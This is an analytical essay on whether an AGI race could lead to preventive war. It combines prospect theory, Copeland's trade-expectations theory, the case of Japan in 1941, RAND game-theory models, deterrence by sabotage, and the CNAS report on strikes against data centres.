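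## Expected futures as the baseline from which losses are counted

If B keeps its promise and A ends up with 30 percent of a very rich future, A's citizens would be many times better off than they are today. A's leaders might still see this as a defeat if they had been counting on half. The attack rule compares what A would have after a war with what it would have in peace, and leaves out what A had expected.

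### Gains, losses and the reference point

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people facing a risk usually judge each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, often what they currently have, rather than by their total wealth. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, and people who prefer a sure gain to a gamble will often gamble to avoid a sure loss.

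Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured these tendencies in 25 graduate students, who chose repeatedly between gambles and certain amounts of money. The typical student thought a 75 percent chance of winning $100 was worth only $52, and that a 75 percent chance of losing $100 was as bad as losing $63 for certain. On average, the first gamble gains $75 and the second loses $75, so the students were cautious about gains and willing to take risks over losses. They accepted an even chance of losing $100 only if they had an equal chance of winning about $202.

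Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to each student's choices. With the median results, it is

value of gaining x = x^0.88

value of losing x = −2.25 × x^0.88

The factor of 2.25 makes losses weigh more than twice as much as gains of the same size. The exponent makes each further dollar count slightly less than the one before, so an even chance of losing $200 feels about 8 percent less bad than losing $100 for certain.

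### When expectations set the reference point

In most early experiments, researchers treated what people already had as the reference point. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, propose that the reference point is what people recently expected to have. In their example, an employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, even if the salary makes her richer than before. They argue that the older experiments fit their theory too, because the participants probably expected to keep what they had.

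A state could be in the employee's position. If A's government has told voters for years that AI will pay for their pensions, 30 percent of the post-AI future may feel like a loss. People who expect to be a thousand times richer will be disappointed to be 600 times richer. This weakens Drexler's case for sharing, because he assumes that people will judge the future from their present position.

Kőszegi and Rabin also assume that people forecast sensibly. If A's leaders have understood for years that a stronger B will offer them only 30 percent, they already expect 30 percent and don't count getting it as a loss. A feeling of loss requires a surprise, such as news that B's laboratories are much further ahead than anyone thought. The feeling could also continue after the surprise. In the model, someone who learns five minutes beforehand that she won't get a long-expected $100 still counts it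 as a loss.

Kőszegi and Rabin's follow-up, *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, finds that the original pattern of prospect theory appears when a risk comes as a surprise. People who have anticipated a risk and the chance to insure against it are more cautious, but those who expected to take a risk are less averse to it and to additional risks. A country that had planned for years to fight B might therefore be less averse to war than one that had never considered it.

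### What A's expectations do to the attack rule

Suppose A has its usual 60 percent chance of winning and 30 percent share in peace, and F is large enough to make the strait and the fixed cost of war negligible. If A is counting on a share r of the future, victory brings a gain or loss of 1−k−r, defeat a loss of r, and peace a gain or loss of 0.3−r. The next table uses the 1992 formula to show how destructive a war would have to be before A preferred peace.

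| Share A is counting on (r) | Turning point for k if peace brings 30 percent for certain | If peace brings an even chance of 60 percent or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 10 percent | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 30 percent | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| 50 percent | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Risk-neutral A, whatever it expects | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the middle column, an A that was counting on half of the future accepts slightly more destruction than a risk-neutral A, 0.53 against 0.50. The difference is small because near the turning point every outcome, even victory, falls short of what A expected, so the weight of 2.25 multiplies all the outcomes equally and cancels out. That leaves only the exponent of 0.88, which has little effect because it is close to 1.

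The largest effect in the middle column is towards peace. If A counts on 30 percent and is certain to get it, peace brings no loss, while defeat would bring a painful one. A then attacks only if war would destroy less than 22 percent of the future. If war would destroy a tenth of it, and the strait and the fixed cost are put back in, this A would attack only if F exceeded about 54, compared with 10 in the original example. An A that counted on the strait and half of the future would attack once F exceeded about 11.5.

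In the last column, peace still brings A 30 percent on average, but A might get nothing, and an A that was counting on 30 percent becomes the most willing of all to fight. Many arguments that loss aversion keeps states peaceful assume that doing nothing is safe. According to adambrown.info's *prospect theory rational choice and international relations*, Levy objected in 1997 that foreign policy rarely offers a risk-free option, since even keeping things as they are involves risk. A's share in peace depends on B's future behaviour, so the last column is probably closer to A's real situation.

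These calculations leave out another part of prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and high ones. By their formula, a 60 percent chance of a gain counts as about 47 percent. With this adjustment, the turning point for an A that expected nothing and would get 30 percent for certain drops from 0.46 to 0.30, while the turning point for an A that expected half stays at 0.53. How A's leaders frame the choice would then matter much more.

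A richer future doesn't by itself strengthen any of this. Tversky and Kahneman found that multiplying all the stakes by a factor multiplied the students' valuations by about the same factor. So if A's expectations grow in proportion to F, scale invariance holds again and the turning points don't move.

### A bleak forecast without loss aversion

A poor forecast can influence A's leaders even if they don't feel a loss. Dale Copeland makes this argument about trade in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). According to Snyder's summary in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (2016), whether trade promotes peace or war depends on what states expect from future trade and whether they think interdependence will benefit them or make them vulnerable.

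Copeland assumes that leaders are rational and risk-neutral, value the future as much as the present and care only about their country's security. He sets out the theory in a discussion with three critics, McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*. In his example, a state's output is 100 without trade and 110 with it. If its partner then cuts it off, output drops to 85, because the state has specialised and can't quickly make what it used to buy. It therefore has 25 to lose: 10 from the gain from trade and 15 from the cost of adjusting. The state has good reason to keep the peace as long as it expects trade to continue, but it may consider war if it expects a cut-off.

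Patrick Shea, one of the critics, points out that the state could relearn its old trades and return to 100. Copeland replies that its rivals might have reached 115 to 130 by then, and that a state concerned with security cares about its relative position. A would be in the same situation if its factories came to depend on B's models and B then switched them off.

In the attack rule, a bleak forecast like this lowers s, which makes war more attractive even to a government with no emotional reaction to the forecast. Copeland's leaders consider only their current prospects, so their earlier expectations make no difference. If one state expected 10 percent of the future last year and another expected 50 percent, but both now expect 30 percent with certainty, they should behave identically. In the table, however, their turning points are 0.34 and 0.53.

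### Japan in 1941

Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 could fit either account. In July, Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, and the American government froze Japan's assets and cut off the oil its economy depended on. Japan had enough oil in reserve for perhaps two years. At a conference with the emperor in November, the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, warned that Japan might become "a third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing.

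In *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions*, Ariel Levi and Glen Whyte (1997) searched transcripts of the leaders' discussions for the reference points they used, and report that these were systematically related to how risky a course the speakers recommended. The group saw its options as a choice between losses, and they conclude that it went to war to avoid a loss that otherwise looked certain. Taliaferro (2004), in *Power Politics and the Balance of Risk*, similarly argues that great-power leaders start risky interventions in distant regions because they are averse to losing relative power, status or prestige, and that they often persist even as the costs mount. His book *Balancing risks* applies the theory to Japan's war in China and its decision to fight the United States.

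The transcripts are better evidence than an account written afterwards because they record what people said before the attack. But as with the German generals of 1914, gloomy language doesn't show whether a speaker feared decline or already wanted war.

Copeland explains the same decision without loss aversion. Japan's leaders knew they might eventually recover from an oil embargo, but the United States and the Soviet Union had plenty of oil and would keep growing in the meantime. An introduction printed with Levy's *Preventive War* describes Copeland's Japan as driven by "better-now-than-later and lesser-of-two-evils logic". Tojo's warning fits this explanation as well as the one based on loss aversion.

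Shea argues that if Japan's leaders were worried about future trade, they should have attacked before the embargo, or even before world trade collapsed around 1930. Copeland answers that nobody in the 1920s foresaw the collapse, and that in 1941 Japan tried three rounds of diplomacy before it gave up in late November. He also thinks Roosevelt kept the embargo, knowing it would probably lead to war, because Japan would have used any oil it got to attack the Soviet Union. Copeland calls this answer controversial. If he is right, Japan's leaders correctly expected a worse peace and could not have negotiated their way out of it.

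The odds of winning might separate the two accounts. Benjamin Fordham, another of the critics, notes that many Japanese leaders thought they would probably lose. Suppose that defeat is worth 0, the empire they wanted is worth 100, and they believed they had a one in five chance of winning. A risk-neutral government would fight only if peace were worth less than 20. A government that was counting on the full 100, and weighed losses and probabilities like the students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, would fight if peace were worth less than about 37. Most of the difference comes from the probabilities, because their formula treats a four in five chance of losing as only two in three.

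Loss framing would therefore matter more for a state with poor odds, like Japan, than for A with its 60 percent chance. But it would have changed Japan's decision only if its leaders valued peace at between 20 and 37 on this scale, which no transcript could establish. Fordham suggests a third explanation, that political assassinations and other pressures had left Japan with leaders who cared so much about its status as a great power that they would accept a probable defeat to keep it. Leaders who rated submission barely above defeat would have attacked under the plain rule, even without loss aversion.

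The choice of reference point is also open to dispute. Japanese troops had been in China for years, and the American government wanted them out. Withdrawal was a heavy loss compared with Japan's position in 1941, but much of it wasn't a loss compared with 1936, before the full-scale invasion. Richard Maass, the third critic, raises the same difficulty for Copeland, because he can't tell Japan's fear of decline from its desire to dominate the region. Japan had been trying to control Manchuria for half a century, so its leaders may have come to see that control as something they already had.

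### How far the evidence reaches

Prospect theory itself has held up well. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and found the original pattern on 94 percent of the questions, though often with smaller effects. A later review of 607 estimates by Alexander Brown and colleagues estimated the average weight on losses at close to 2, a little below the 2.25 estimated for the students in the 1992 study. Using 2 instead of 2.25 would not change the 0.53 for an A that had counted on half of the future.

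Politicians seem to have these biases too. Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found that the wording strongly affected the risks they chose to take. The politicians were also more likely than other citizens to stick to policies described as the status quo. This is useful evidence about A's leaders, but the problems were hypothetical, and a group of ministers advised by generals and economists might correct one another's mistakes or make them worse. Levy's objection also applies, because psychologists developed and tested the theory on individuals, not groups.

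Kőszegi and Rabin warn that when people face large losses of wealth, their willingness to gamble to avoid a loss is likely to be counteracted by the fact that the last few dollars matter most. Someone who owes $500 may bet another $500 to get even, but few people would bet their home and their children's food. If A's leaders thought defeat could mean ruin, the loss frame might not make them any bolder. The table values defeat only as the loss of the future A had expected, so it leaves out nuclear retaliation, which could make defeat much worse.

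The most serious objection is that scholars usually choose the reference point after they know what happened. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that no formal theory of framing was available. Kőszegi and Rabin supplied a rule, but they concede that someone still has to judge which expectations count as recent. A historian can nearly always find something that the leaders of an attacking state felt they were losing, and can say that leaders who didn't attack had accepted their position, so a theory used this way can't be proved wrong.

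Copeland's theory has a related weakness. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that studies like his don't trace trade expectations to objective features of the international system, so researchers have to infer them from documents. Copeland says the evidence supports his theory in about 87 percent of the 40 periods he examined between 1790 and 1991. Fordham replies that Copeland looked only at crises and wars and the years leading up to them. The sample leaves out relations between the United States and Britain after 1896, which stayed peaceful. The 87 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how often leaders who expected the worst still kept the peace.

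A fair test would have to establish what a government was counting on before the bad news arrived. For A, budgets would be better evidence than speeches, because heavy borrowing against expected AI revenue would show in advance what the government thinks it is owed. A government that first claims a right to half of the future during a crisis may only be looking for support for a war it already wants.

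## How recent studies of an AI race weigh the two effects

A's claim to half of the post-AI future matters to its leaders only if they expect that future to come. In the first worked example, A gained 21.6 by attacking when F was 100 and war would destroy a tenth of the future. If A's leaders instead give this future only a 5 percent chance and otherwise expect no boom, they treat F as 5, and attacking leaves them 1.2 worse off than peace.

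Leaders who doubt the boom also see less harm in war. If war would destroy 60 percent of the future's value, attacking is 8.4 worse than peace for leaders who are sure of the boom, but only 2.7 worse for leaders who give it a 5 percent chance. A's leaders have to take AI seriously before either adviser's argument can persuade them.

### What leaders would have to believe

Leaders in A who take AI seriously may expect it to make the world much richer, which raises F. Separately, they may expect the first country to reach AGI to dominate the others, which lowers s. The next table shows what A would gain or lose by attacking under each combination of these expectations, if it has its usual 60 percent chance of winning and war would destroy a quarter of the future.

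| | A expects half of the future in peace | A expects B to dominate and leave it 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Modest growth (F = 4) | −2.6 | −0.8 |
| Explosive growth (F = 100) | −7.4 | +37.6 |

A attacks only if it holds both beliefs. An A that expects great riches and a fair share of them has the most to lose from an attack. (If war would destroy only a tenth of the future, this A would attack too, but for a gain of just 1.6.)

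In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined whether competition over AGI could lead to preventive war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the final version, which puts the odds of an attack highest when leaders expect both explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last. This agrees with the table.

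Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments. Keeping leaders ignorant about powerful AI seems irresponsible, but leaders who understand how powerful it could be may be more willing to attack. The problem may be narrower than he suggests, because the dangerous message is that the winner will take everything. Telling A's leaders that AI will make everyone rich and that followers usually catch up would make them more peaceful.

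A series of RAND exercises offers some evidence that this belief changes what people recommend. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants' advice on how the American government should respond to an AGI depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. But participants brought their own beliefs to the exercises, and people who favour aggressive policies may be quicker to see a first-mover advantage.

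It is harder to tell what the two governments believe. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Both statements are about winning, and the belief that one side will win lowers s for the loser. But they are weak evidence, because a president may want to encourage American companies without expecting the winner to rule the world.

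Chinese officials seem less preoccupied with AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. But it is not the main goal of Chinese AI researchers the way it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that China's beliefs will roughly follow the facts, because China has good reasons to watch American AI closely and American companies probably can't keep their technical progress secret from its spies. The paper also gives a counterargument, that doubt about whether today's methods will lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in America. If the Chinese doubters are wrong, they might keep the peace for years and then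 change their minds suddenly, with little time left to consider anything except an attack.

### Which state would attack first

The final version of RAND's study, as Clark quotes it, lists four variables that affect the risk of a preventive attack. Each corresponds to part of the attack rule.

| Variable in the study | Where it enters the attack rule |
|---|---|
| The expected shift in the balance of power | How small A's share in peace (s) will be |
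| How well preventive action would work | A's chance of winning (q) |
| What preventive action would cost | The fixed cost (c) and the share of the future destroyed (k) |
| Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable, including harsh demands once it is stronger | Also s |

The size of the future can enter through the first variable, if growth gives B a stronger army, or through the third, if a war would wreck the growth that A was hoping for, but it isn't a separate variable. Both possibilities appear in the study's warning that leaders might "roll the iron dice" only if they believed that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, and that they could stop this without escalation to a general war that might bring the same fate.

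Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios in which pressure for prevention could lead to war, and judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Nobody has fought a war over AGI, so this judgement rests on reasoning rather than past cases. A low probability could still be alarming if the war might become nuclear.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. Once B has AGI and A is catching up, B is ahead but its lead is shrinking, and it is better placed to fight than A was before B got AGI.

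Suppose B would have a 90 percent chance of winning at that point. A war would cost B half the value of the strait and destroy 5 percent of the future. If B lets A catch up, each country gets half. B follows the same rule as A, so it attacks once F passes about 1.7, compared with A's threshold of 10 in the first worked example. B's leaders would also know that AGI was real, so disbelief would no longer hold them back.

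These numbers leave out A's nuclear weapons. If F were very large and B would lose its whole share of the future in a nuclear reply, a risk-neutral B would still attack if it thought the chance of that reply was below about 42 percent. A much smaller chance would deter a more cautious government. B could also try to keep its monopoly by restricting chip sales, which is much safer than war.

The finding suggests that states in A's position rarely attack, but A's leaders could conclude from it that B will attack them as soon as B has AGI. That would lower the value of peace for A and give A another reason to strike now.

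### Making an attack less likely to work

Clark reports RAND's advice to spread data centres out, harden them and build spare ones, so that an attacker can't stop a programme by hitting a few vital sites. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make resilience the centre of a US strategy. They blame the danger on the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They would rather prepare to survive a rival's lead than try to win the race or slow it down, so they also recommend developing defences against an enemy's AI-enabled forces.

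Resilience raises A's threshold for attacking by making A less likely to win, but lowers it by reducing the damage war would do. Suppose B's hardened data centres cut A's chance of winning from 60 to 40 percent and the share of the future that war would destroy from 10 to 5 percent. A's threshold rises from 10 to 32.5. If only the damage falls and A's chance of winning stays at 60 percent, the threshold drops slightly, to 8.9. Protecting hospitals and power grids is worthwhile for other reasons, but it deters an attack only if it also makes the attack more likely to fail.

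Better defences also help a country that falls behind. If the United States could hold off a rival that had AGI, American leaders would expect a larger share in peace and have less reason to attack. But the defences would have to work against weapons that nobody has seen yet, which makes this the harder half of the strategy to carry out.

### Two models of the race

Two other RAND publications use game theory to study the race itself. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose between developing AGI at a baseline speed and accelerating, which means taking less care over risks. In the model, one of them is certain to get AGI first.

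Let W be what the first country receives and L what the second receives, mostly by adopting the technology later. (The study uses the letters A and B for these payoffs.) If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm worth D, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. When both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. When only one accelerates, the careful country comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. A country therefore gains by accelerating alone if

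(0.5 − x)(W − L) > D

Suppose W is 100, L is 40 and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone is worth an extra 0.2 × 60 = 12, before subtracting the harm. If D is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does and both end up with 60 on average when they could have had 70. If D is 15, neither country gains by accelerating alone. But if one expects the other to accelerate, it will do the same, because it will suffer the harm anyway.

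A's second adviser worries about the gap between W and L. If AI made both countries richer by 1,000 without widening the gap, the rule would not change, so in this model a rich future is dangerous only if the leader keeps more of it than the follower.

The model includes the first adviser's worry about destruction as part of D, but D has a fixed size. If W and L both grow tenfold and D stays at 15, accelerating alone is worth 120 before the harm, and two countries that would have been careful now race. If the harm grew in proportion to the payoffs, they would race only when it was less than about 17 percent of what a country could expect on average, however rich the future was. Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation that their model treats harm and reward as independent. Here too, whether riches make states more reckless depends on whether the cost is fixed or proportional.

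By one estimate, AI could be worth $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year. That would be a gain of 16 to 23 percent in world output, which is roughly $110 trillion according to the figures in Bloomberg Economics's study of a war over Taiwan. A gain of that size is a good reason for companies to invest, but it is far less than the manyfold growth that makes F large enough to dominate A's decision.

In a second version of the game, the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, and earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Keeping both countries careful gets harder as AGI seems closer. Suppose D is 10 and accelerating alone is worth an extra 2 when AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10 percent, two careful countries stay careful as long as caution earns each of them at least 0.22 more per round than accelerating alone would. Caution must earn at least 2 more if the chance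 is 50 percent, and at least 18 more if it is 90 percent.

In practice, caution probably earns less than accelerating, because companies that release new models sooner attract more customers. If accelerating alone earned a country 1 more per round and AGI had a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, D would have to be above 21 for caution to hold. A country could also punish a rival for accelerating by doing the same, but only if it could detect the cheating. This threat would stop working once AGI arrived, because that ends the game, just as a decisive war does in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment.

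In Abraham and colleagues' model, each country chooses only its speed and can't damage the other's programme, so war appears only as an accident that racing makes more likely. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds sabotage. The United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

In an invented example, two countries each grow by 10 if both cooperate and by 4 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it grows by 12 and the other by 1. Each therefore does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. This remains true if AI makes all these numbers ten times larger, so the prospect of faster growth doesn't by itself bring about cooperation. It would if sabotage destroyed enough of the saboteur's own growth to reduce the 12 to less than 10, which could happen if the two economies depended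 heavily on each other.

Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might provide, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. A wonder weapon adds to the payoff for dominance. If it were worth 5 to a lone saboteur, the 12 in the example would become 17, and cooperation would need much more protection. The result for repeated play seems to conflict with Abraham and colleagues' finding that repetition can help when AGI is far off. One possible reason is that sabotage harms a rival directly, so a state that cheats early may weaken the other's ability to punish it later.

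Finally, Root adds dangers that both countries share and that accumulate, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI and AI that pursues the wrong goals. These could create conditions for cooperation. In Tan's model, by contrast, a shared disaster made no difference. The two results are compatible if racing increases the danger in Root's model, because restraint then makes both countries safer, whereas Tan's risk was the same whoever deployed first.

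| Model | What a state can do | Payoff for being ahead | What conflict costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Develop carefully or accelerate | W − L | A fixed harm that both countries suffer |
| Root | Cooperate or sabotage, and in a later version strike first | The advantage of sabotaging alone, later also wonder weapons | Lost growth, later also shared dangers |
| The attack rule | Settle or start a war | q(1−k) − s, as a share of F | A fixed cost and a share of the future |

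Neither RAND model covers preventive war. A country that speeds up its AI development or hacks a laboratory doesn't expect its rival to bomb its cities in return. The models explain why two states might compete dangerously, but even if both models are right, Burdette and Demelash could still be correct that war is unlikely.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call their plan for deterrence by sabotage "mutually assured AI malfunction". In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) describe it as an analogue of nuclear deterrence.

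The threat works only if it makes a bid to dominate AI worth less to B than restraint. Suppose B can keep half of the future by holding back, and a successful bid would bring it nine tenths. A threatens to wreck equipment worth 2 if B tries. This deters B only if B thinks A would succeed at least two thirds of the time when F is 10, or 95 percent of the time when F is 100. If a failed bid instead cost B a tenth of the future, 80 percent would be enough at any F. So a richer future weakens the deterrent when sabotage destroys only machines, but not when it costs B a fixed share of the future.

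Mazarr, writing again in 2026, thinks the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

If Mazarr is right about the targets, A must choose between an attack that is likely to fail and a nuclear war that would destroy most of what it was trying to save. Under the attack rule, neither is worthwhile. A's threat is credible only if A would be better off carrying it out, which requires a good chance of success, limited destruction and a poor share in peace. A would consider a preventive war under the same conditions anyway. Cyberattacks are less destructive and so easier to threaten convincingly, but Rendall and colleagues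 say it is unclear whether they would be enough.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence imply that racing would make war between great powers more likely. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If so, other states would have strong reason to stop an American project. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would also make people more likely to lose control of AI and would undermine liberal democracy.

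If a government cares only about survival, neither growth nor prosperity affects its choice between war and peace. Suppose A thinks there is a 25 percent chance that B will win the race and destroy A. A war would certainly stop B but would have a 20 percent chance of destroying A. A would attack, whether AI was going to make the world a hundred times richer or no richer at all. If the war had a 30 percent chance of destroying A, A would keep the peace, again regardless of how much richer AI would make the world.

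This is a good objection to anyone who holds both assumptions, but it works only if the rival holds them too. If the United States expected a decisive advantage and China's leaders didn't, the United States could race for some time without provoking an attack. But a crash programme would be hard to hide, and might convince China's leaders that the advantage would be decisive. If Fearon is right that nuclear powers are secure, neither side could expect a decisive advantage, and much of the reason to race would disappear.

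Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a first strike could make governments quick to use force in a crisis, even if the fear were mistaken. They want the United States to put AI safety first and avoid provoking a race, especially since China doesn't yet seem determined to race.

### Strikes on data centres

In August 2026, Stokes's report for CNAS brought the idea of bombing data centres to a wider public. It assumes that AGI is close or exists and divides the contest into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it alone, and both have it. A state in A's position would face its decision in the second phase, and a state trying to preserve a monopoly would face its own in the third.

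CNAS is more cautious than the race models about the size of the prize. It argues that AGI wouldn't automatically bring dominance. A country would have to turn it into wealth, power and influence through particular tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and this would sometimes fail. Leaders who accepted this would expect a larger share after losing the race, so they would have less reason to attack.

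According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes considers what the United States could do if China were ahead, including infiltrating or hacking China's AGI systems. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He describes missiles and bombs as the last option, with the greatest danger of escalation. CNAS's list of recommendations doesn't include bombing, although TechRadar's headline suggests that Stokes recommends it. CNAS does want American officials to rehearse when and how they would act against a Chinese AGI programme.

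Two other CNAS recommendations would affect the payoffs more directly. CNAS wants the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. If theft worked, China's lead would be less valuable and an attack less tempting. CNAS also wants better ways to track how close a country is to AGI, which might supply some of the information that Mazarr says a government would lack. Better tracking could let leaders wait for evidence, but they could also learn from it that their last chance to attack had come.

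TechRadar objects that if fear of a rival's AGI justified American strikes, it would equally justify Chinese ones. This is correct as a point about incentives, because the attack rule doesn't depend on which country is A. TechRadar also mentions that Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centres and knocked some American military systems offline. These attacks show that missiles can disrupt AI, but not how a nuclear power would respond to strikes on its own territory.

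The Chinese state newspaper Global Times attacked the report in an editorial. It called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism", pointed out that both countries have nuclear weapons and promised that China wouldn't let "this fantasy succeed". It warned that the global digital order would collapse once governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat.

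The editorial isn't a statement of military policy, but its references to nuclear weapons were surely meant to make an attack look dangerous. It treats the report as the latest step in an American effort to contain Chinese technology and is not concerned with the wealth AGI might bring. Publishing the report may also affect s, because Chinese leaders who had not worried about AGI now know that a former White House official has discussed bombing their data centres over it, and they may expect less generous treatment if the United States develops AGI first.

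Official diplomacy has been calmer. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and instructed their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. CNAS recommends including AGI in such talks. The two governments could usefully discuss what each would regard as a dangerous threshold, since CNAS warns that AGI may not arrive as a single event that outsiders can observe.
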